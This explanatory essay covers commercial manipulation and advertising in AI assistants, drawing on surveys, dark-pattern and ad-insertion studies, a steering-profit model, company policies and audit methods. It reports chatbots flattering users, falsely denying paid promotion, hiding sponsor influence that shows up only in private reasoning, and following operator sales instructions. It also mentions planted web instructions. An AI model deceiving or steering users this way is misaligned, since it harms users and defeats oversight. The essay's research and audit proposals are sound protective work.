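Surveys can measure how much people trust companies with their data. *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (Palstra, 2026) reports a November survey of just over 1,000 adults in each of six EU countries. Between 52% and 72% did not trust companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to protect their personal data when developing AI. Between 73% and 87% opposed companies training AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later.

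The campaign group People vs Big Tech paid for the survey and opposes the Digital Omnibus, so it had a reason to ask these questions. Different wording might have changed the answers by several points but probably would not have turned 73% opposition into support. The question about trust covered several companies at once, so it cannot show whether people distrust OpenAI for its own conduct or for Meta's. A single survey also can't show whether trust has fallen.

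People seem to trust AI much more in practice than they say they do. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that Britons worry about AI, especially privacy and trust, but half of them use it every week. According to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits from concern about this. A user may reasonably decide that an embarrassing question is safer with a distant company than with a neighbour.

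With advertising, too, what people say differs from what companies see them do. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* describes an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, published in February 2026 as OpenAI began testing ads. In the survey, 63% said ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed. On 26 March, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people dismissed the ads.

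Both reports could be accurate, because people often predict their own reactions badly and OpenAI kept its ads outside the answers. But OpenAI gave no figures and did not say what its trust metrics were. A low dismissal rate could mean that people liked the ads or that they ignored them. Neither report shows whether ads changed how much people used ChatGPT. A count of daily users would also miss someone who kept asking it for recipes but stopped asking what to buy.

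OpenAI could settle this by withholding ads from a random group of free users and comparing how often each group returned and asked for shopping advice. Researchers with usage data could also compare the United States, where ads launched in February, with Britain, where they arrived by August. A drop in American use during the spring that did not occur in Britain would suggest that ads had some effect.

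### What passes as normal help

Users won't lose trust over a dark pattern they mistake for good service. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues studied which dark patterns people recognise. They interviewed 34 regular users of AI assistants, aged 18 to 29, for an hour or more each. Participants read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Each contained a user's message and two possible replies, one neutral and one with a dark pattern. The interviewers did not reveal that one reply contained a dark pattern, but asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

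| What the manipulative reply did | Recognised by |
|---|---|
| Added Amazon products to advice about bedroom lighting | 31 of 34 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padded the answer to a simple coding question | 19 of 34 |
| Flattered the user about their IQ | 17 of 34 |
| Summarised a paywalled article without explaining its source | 15 of 34 |

Participants who didn't recognize the padding mistook it for thoroughness, and many mistook flattery for politeness, some even when the stakes were high. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the assistant replied that it was proud of them. One participant found this "heart-warming" but felt deceived after she considered the more cautious reply.

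The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people recognised the patterns. It reports recognition in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also an average of about 7.5 out of 11 patterns per person (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had defined the pattern, since the paper puts the number who recognised flattery at 17 in one place and 25 in another.

Even 68% is probably far more than people would notice on their own. In the e-book experiment, only 22% of people whose chatbot was told to sell reported any bias. Shi and colleagues showed participants a neutral answer beside the manipulative one and asked directly about manipulation. Someone using an assistant at home sees only one answer and isn't asked whether it is manipulative. The study's participants were also young, and many studied computing, though self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear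 effect on recognition.

In 57 of the 310 cases (18%) where people recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply. Eight of the 25 who recognised the flattery preferred the flattering reply, compared with one of the 31 who recognised the product promotion. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Others disliked what they saw but felt they could do little about it except stop using the product.

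Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. For a reply with invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. One thought a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area".

Whom users blame affects what a company stands to lose. If they blame "the AI" or their own gullibility, they may go on trusting the company that trained the model and could have tested it. Researchers who survey only trust in AI would miss this, so they should also ask users whom they hold responsible when an assistant misleads them.

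### Ads that made the answers look better

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would notice ads written into a chatbot's answers. Their chatbot looked like ChatGPT, guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, and worked a relevant product into its replies. The researchers told 179 American adults that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

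The software randomly gave each person a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads and a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5. The ads averaged nearly eight per conversation.

People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible, helpful and convincing than the one without ads. One reason may be that some of them mistook the product links for references. One wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Others noticed Coursera or LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular.

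The label lowered every rating compared with unlabelled ads, though people still rated the labelled GPT-4o chatbot as more helpful and credible than the version without ads. A different group rated each version, so the ratings do not show anyone's trust before and after a disclosure. Each group had only about 30 people, so small differences could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues show the ratings in a chart but do not give the figures in the main text.

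The closest evidence on how people react when they find out about the ads comes from the end of the session, when participants answered questions about them. Many who had praised the chatbot then called the ads manipulative or intrusive, and some felt tricked. They were partly reacting to being asked whether the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. Still, their reactions suggest that they had liked the chatbot's answers without approving of how it produced them.

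About half of the people shown the label said they had not noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them. When one person asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, the chatbot said no. People apparently expect to be able to ask an assistant about its motives, so a false answer could mislead them more than a missing label.

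Tang and colleagues also gave standard test questions to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with and without the ad instructions. Another model judged the answers with ads to be worse in every category, and scores on some knowledge and coding tests fell by two or three points. Quality seems to have fallen slightly in these tests, while ratings rose in the user study, though the comparison is rough because the two used different models.

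In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who used a chatbot, even one told to sell, were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search engine, but no more confident that their book suited them. A bookshop relying on satisfaction scores would have seen no reason to change the sales instructions.

### Why honesty may earn no premium

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw them, average quality falls, and the price falls further.

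The same could happen to assistants. Suppose users would pay $20 a month for an honest assistant and $8 for a steered one. The honest provider needs $16 to cover its costs, while the steered one needs only $6, because sponsors pay the rest. If half the assistants are honest but users can't tell which, they will pay about $14 for any of them. The honest provider loses money at that price, so it closes or starts taking commissions. Once users realise that only steered assistants remain, they will pay only $8. They would have paid $16 for an honest one, but no provider can convince them that its assistant is honest.

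Steering is harder to discover than a defect in a car, because the car eventually breaks down, while someone who was steered into paying $90 too much for a decent mattress may never know. Tang and colleagues' ratings suggest that the incentives could be even worse than in Akerlof's used-car example, since the chatbot that labelled its ads scored lower than the one that hid them.

Real markets rarely collapse this completely, because buyers learn something from experience and from each other. Akerlof also pointed to remedies such as guarantees, brand names and licences. A provider can promise not to take money for recommendations, but a competitor that does take money can make the same promise just as easily. The promise helps the honest provider only if outsiders can check it or if breaking it is expensive.

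### When steering pays

A simple model shows how much depends on whether users notice. Steering increases profit if

g × m > d × V

Steering customers toward a sponsored product is profitable when g × m is greater than d × V. Here g is the increase in the share of customers who buy the product, m is the extra profit on each of those sales, d is the chance that a customer notices the steering, and V is the future profit the company loses if she leaves. Dividing both sides by g and V gives the equivalent condition that m ÷ V is greater than d ÷ g.

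The e-book experiment gives rough values for g and d. Here g is the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, minus the 20% expected by chance.

| | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over chance (g) | 41.2 points | 20.7 points |
| Reported any bias (d) | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Profit per sale needed, as a share of V | 0.54 | 0.71 |

If a lost customer costs the company $100, persuasion pays when each extra sale earns more than $54, and concealed persuasion pays when each earns more than $71. Concealment is not more profitable in this model because it gives up half of the extra sales, even though customers are less likely to notice the persuasion. At $80 a sale, ordinary persuasion would earn about $10.70 per customer after expected losses, and concealed persuasion about $2.

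This result depends on what counts as noticing. If only customers who correctly identify the promoted products leave, the required shares fall to 0.43 and 0.46, which removes most of concealment's disadvantage. About 11% of people also reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. If those people would have left anyway, steering accounts for only the extra 11.6 and 3.9 points, and the required shares become 0.28 and 0.19. Concealment would then pay at lower margins than ordinary persuasion. However, a difference of 3.9 points in groups of about 400 people could easily be chance.

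The model also assumes that every customer who notices leaves and that no other customer does. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study sometimes preferred a reply they knew was manipulative, so some customers who notice would probably stay. If half of them stayed, the required shares would halve to 0.27 and 0.35. But someone who notices can also warn others, possibly millions if that person is a journalist. V would then include all the customers who left as a result.

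V also varies greatly between companies. A website that sells a customer one mattress every ten years loses little if she never returns, so steering her is profitable at almost any margin. The provider of a general assistant loses much more when a monthly subscriber leaves. The risk of losing customers should therefore restrain the large providers more than the many small operators that build on their models.

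Repeated use gives people more chances to notice. If each conversation carries the same independent chance d, the chance of noticing at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ:

| Steered conversations | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 92% | 79% |

Suppose a customer discusses mattresses with an assistant five times, buys one, and then decides whether to keep using the assistant. Because the company risks being caught in all five conversations but makes only one sale, that sale would have to earn 1.7 times the customer's value with ordinary persuasion and 2.6 times with concealment. If she bought something in every conversation, the extra sales would build up along with the risk, and the required earnings per sale would stay at 0.54 times her value with ordinary persuasion and 0.71 times with concealment.

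In practice, the chance of noticing probably rises more slowly than the formula implies. Someone who misses the steering once may be trusting and likely to miss it again, or may come to see it as how assistants normally talk. A company can also limit its steering to valuable sales. The e-book experiment can't show how large these effects are, because each person shopped only once. An independent audit would avoid the problem, since one published finding could alert all of a company's customers at once, including those who would never have noticed the steering themselves.

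## Where companies have drawn the line

Some providers have published rules for how their models should treat users and made promises about the business around the model, such as where ads can appear. The rules and promises need separate checks, because an honest model can run on a page full of trackers, and a company that sells no ads can still train its model to flatter people. Both protect users much better if outsiders can find out when a company breaks them.

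### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

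Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, the model should serve what people want, not just follow their literal words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should raise facts and consequences that the user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user. If a woman with no savings plans to quit her job and sell mattresses online, the model should mention her lack of savings and still help if she goes ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear.

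The main rule on manipulation is older. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged. The promise is firm but hard to apply because it sets no threshold. For example, it is unclear whether a bookshop's bot would break the promise by describing unsponsored books dully. The 2025 edition also barred the model from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

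OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. An operator can overrule a user unless one of OpenAI's higher-ranking rules forbids it. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI defended this by saying it trusted that operators who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". But competition discourages only practices that customers notice, and in the e-book experiment fewer than a quarter of the people whose chatbot was told to sell reported any bias.

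OpenAI also made extra promises for ChatGPT, including openness about the important rules behind its behaviour, and encouraged but did not require operators to follow them. It reasoned that users can always go to ChatGPT instead. That option does little to help a visitor to a back-pain site who doesn't know that the site's bot is run on behalf of a mattress company.

The Spec's ranking gives web pages and tool results no authority, so a model that follows the Spec should ignore a hidden instruction to praise a mattress. But it could still pass on a sponsored result from a shopping tool without the "sponsored" label.

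The new guidance on memory is more specific. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should not use what it knows about a user "merely because it is available". OpenAI borrows Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity" and gives the example of a user who once mentioned her pregnancy. If she later asks the model to draft a message to her colleagues, the message must not reveal it. The model should also answer fully and accurately when a user asks how it used her context.

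Users can test part of this by asking the same question with memory on and off. The model's own explanation is less reliable, since it may sound right and be wrong. These rules apply only to the model. If personalisation is on, ChatGPT's ad system can draw on memories too, and users can't compare the ads they saw with the ones they would otherwise have seen.

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, notes that OpenAI already prohibited sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. The rule didn't prevent the mistake, but it gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Other commitments are harder to test. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that some concern training intent and limits on deployment. Measuring whether ChatGPT flatters people does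 not show researchers what OpenAI meant to train it to do.

### What operators may ask of Claude

Anthropic deals more directly with operators who want something that is bad for users. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, it lets operators limit Claude to certain tasks, give it another name and personality, and have it withhold some information. They may not turn it against the users it is talking to. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should:

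- tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere
- not manipulate them against their interests, for example through false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions
- not deceive them into thinking that they are talking to a human
- refuse to help with illegal acts against them, including unauthorised data collection.

Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Its rule of thumb is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This is close to asking whether the user would accept the influence after a full explanation.

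Under these rules, an operator could have Claude decline legal questions, as WhatsApp wanted from its support chatbot, but Claude should tell the user that it can't help with them. Telling Claude to make users feel guilty for leaving would clearly break the rules. The rules are less clear on sponsored steering, because a business may promote its partners and Anthropic lets operators withhold some facts. In the flight experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely mentioned the sponsorship, and when firmly told to sell books it did not differ significantly from other models. Anthropic released that model before it published the constitution, so the results don't show how newer models behave under the current text, but they do show which cases a new test should include.

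Anyone with a developer account can run such a test fairly easily by acting as an operator, writing a system prompt that tells Claude or a GPT model to frighten customers, and counting how often it complies. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Specific rules are easier to test, because two researchers can more readily agree on whether a model invented a deadline than on whether it cared about the customer. These tests show how a model would respond to an instruction, but not what instructions real operators give.

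### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code on 14 September 2026 to guide the models it develops from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, is open for public consultation, so it may change. It focuses on human control of very powerful AI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft covers Microsoft's in-house models and would bar them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

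The rule about reasoning could matter for ordinary shopping too. In the repeat of the flight experiment, the sponsors appeared in some models' private reasoning but not in their answers, so an auditor who could read that reasoning would have a much better chance of catching the steering. But a draft for in-house models would not necessarily cover every answer in Copilot, which has also used OpenAI's models. Microsoft has a separate code, designed partly with the EU's AI Act in mind, that binds customers who build on its AI services.

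Google's published guidelines for the Gemini app have mainly listed harmful content it should avoid, such as instructions for dangerous activities. They are less useful for judging a conflict between a user and a sponsor. Some of Meta's rules became public only through a leak. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document that permitted Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Before the report, outsiders could observe individual chats but could not have known that the company had approved such replies in writing.

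### Promises about advertising

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares what companies had officially stated about ads and shopping by May 2026. The last column of the table below adds what an outsider could verify.

| Product | The company's position | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads appear below answers and do not influence them | The position, but not the influence |
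| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below answers, with a sentence explaining the connection; the whole session can trigger them | The position and the sentence, but not how the system used the session |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries in search) | Ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the summary | The positions and labels |
| Meta AI | Chats may personalise ads in Meta's other apps | Only rough effects, by comparing test accounts |
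| Perplexity | Advertisers cannot pay for a place among related products | Very little without ranking and payment records |
| Claude | No ads, no advertiser influence and no unrequested product placement | The absence of visible ads, but not of hidden influence |

Anthropic has made the broadest promise, and part of it is the easiest in the table to check, since a single sponsored link beside a chat would break it. Users have to take the rest on trust, as they do with OpenAI. The promise covers Claude itself, but an operator that builds a shopping bot on one of Anthropic's models could still take money for the bot's recommendations. In that case, the customer would rely on Anthropic's constitution for protection.

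### Can advertising stay fair?

The first argument for advertising is that it gives access to people who cannot or will not pay for a subscription. Qiu and Mei add that users with little time may benefit when a system finds a relevant product or summarises good evidence about it. They therefore object to commercial influence only when it involves a conflict of interest. On that view, a labelled ad kept apart from the answer can be fair.

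When Anthropic explained its ad-free policy in February 2026, it argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets and products. An advertising team that misses its target will look for better places to put ads, and the most valuable is inside the assistant's advice.

OpenAI's first year of ads partly fits this argument. The company has since given bids a role in choosing ads and tested Sponsored Agents. But both changes concern the ads, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise about ChatGPT's answers. Companies can also weaken their promises without advertising. Anthropic itself stopped asking users to opt in before it trained on their chats, and any company that sells subscriptions gains when customers find it hard to leave.

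Advertising incentives are a good reason to distrust promises that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to think that every ad-funded assistant will become corrupt. OpenAI would find it difficult to move ads into answers openly, because millions of users would see them. It could far more easily let a model drift towards shopping advice, and users might never know.

### Why a "Featured" badge did not stop Urban

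Browser stores already act as outside checkers for add-ons. Google requires add-ons in the Chrome Web Store to request only the permissions they need. Those that handle user data must also publish a privacy policy and use the data only for their stated purpose. Koi Security quotes Google's ban on selling or transferring user data to advertising platforms, data brokers and other resellers. These rules plainly covered Urban's collection of chats for BiScience's commercial use.

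Google awards its "Featured" badge to add-ons that follow its "technical best practices" and meet a high standard of design, so a well-made VPN could look like a strong candidate whatever its owner did with users' data. Seven of the eight listings that Koi found had a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft, so one careless reviewer is an unlikely explanation.

Timing was probably part of the problem, because a review covers only the version the reviewer saw, and Urban added the copying in an update that browsers installed automatically. Koi does not establish whether Google reviewed that version. Reviewers also can't follow data after it reaches a company's server. But they could have noticed, without any technical skill, that Urban's store page and privacy policy contradicted each other.

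Anyone can download an add-on and read its code, as Koi did, so in that respect outsiders can easily check compliance with the store's rule. But the copying had gone on for five months by then. A store could shorten that period by reviewing any update that starts reading an assistant's pages, and by making the browser ask users for permission again before installing one.

### What better design can and cannot stop

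| Remedy | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only what the task needs | Later misuse or leaks of data that the company never stored | Misuse of sensitive details that the task does need |
| Process chats on the user's device | The provider or its contractors reading them | An add-on that reads the page, or a sponsor's instruction in the local software |
| Keep trackers off chat pages | Titles and prompts reaching analytics and advertising companies | The provider's own use of the chats |
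| Separate the ad system from the answering model | An advertiser's bid directly changing an answer | Training that favours shopping advice, or an operator's instructions |
| Show alternatives and prices | Hiding a cheaper product that is on the list | Slanted descriptions, or removing the product from the list |
| Make exit buttons equally prominent | Pressure from the layout | Pressure from what a companion writes |

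Outsiders can check some of these commitments much more easily than others. A screenshot is enough to check the buttons, and a recording of the browser's traffic will reveal most trackers, but only the company can see whether it has deleted a conversation. Processing conversations on the user's phone avoids that problem because a researcher can check whether any data leaves the device. However, a model small enough to run on a phone will usually give worse answers to difficult medical questions than the provider's largest model.

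Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting less data, making conversations easy to leave and labelling paid recommendations clearly. They want settings that protect privacy by default, and a grace period after a policy changes so that people can adjust their settings. They also suggest showing people summaries of how much they have used the app, and keeping simulated emotion off until the user switches it on. Having emotion off by default would suit a general assistant, where many people want only an answer. It would do less on Replika, because nearly everyone who installs a companion would presumably switch emotion on. Their advice to state each paid plan's limits in advance would help there, since users would know about the paywall before an argument with the companion led them to it.

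The neutral table that worked well in the flight experiment could also become a standard feature. If the software filled in the prices directly from the shop's database, it would be harder for the model to hide the cheaper mattress, though it could still play that mattress down by calling it "adequate" in the next paragraph.

### What an auditor would need to see

Slanted descriptions and hidden instructions call for an outside audit. Qiu and Mei supply a definition that an auditor could use. They measure commercial influence as

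P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the situation, such as the conversation so far. The intervention π might be a line in the system prompt that favours a sponsor, and ∅ means no intervention. "Do" means that the auditor sets the condition instead of just observing what happens. The result is the change in the chance that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user selects it.

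Suppose an auditor sends a back-pain site's bot 400 requests for a mattress with the sponsor's line in place, and the same 400 without it. If the bot recommends Brand X in 60% of the first set and 25% of the second, the line raised the rate by 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. She would need more requests to detect subtler steering, at least 1,600 in each set for a three-point difference if both rates were near 25%.

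Product mentions are the easiest form of influence to detect. Qiu and Mei list three that are harder:

- **Framing:** the assistant describes one type of product more favourably.
- **Redirection:** it moves a conversation about back exercises towards buying a mattress.
- **Preference shaping:** it gradually changes what someone wants over many conversations.

Researchers find that both current ad systems and academic proposals concentrate on product mentions, although other forms of influence may matter more for users' autonomy. An auditor can compare how an assistant describes a product with and without payment. To detect preference shaping, however, she would have to follow real people for months, and there may be no version of the assistant without the influence for comparison.

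Answers alone also don't reveal why an assistant favours Brand X. The manufacturer may have paid, the provider may own the brand, or someone may have planted text on a web page. Qiu and Mei point out that these look similar from outside but need disclosure, competition law and better security, respectively. To tell them apart, the auditor would need the system prompts, the tool results and the payment records. She would also need logs from the live service, because a company could remove the sponsor's line before giving her a copy to test.

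Logs create a privacy problem because they can contain the conversations that users wanted to protect. A company could reduce this problem by logging its instructions to the assistant and sponsored results separately from what users write. The auditor could then send her own questions from test accounts and check that the live service used the same instructions for those accounts as for everyone else's.

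Even a good audit only finds the influence. Qiu and Mei also want users to be able to contest it, for instance by opting out of sponsored recommendations, which the site would have to allow.

Auditing thousands of small operators one by one would be impractical, but most of them send their system prompts through a few large providers. OpenAI and Anthropic could require operators to declare paid recommendations, and search the prompts they process for undeclared sponsors. This would miss an operator that, for example, removed a cheaper mattress from its database before the list reached the model.
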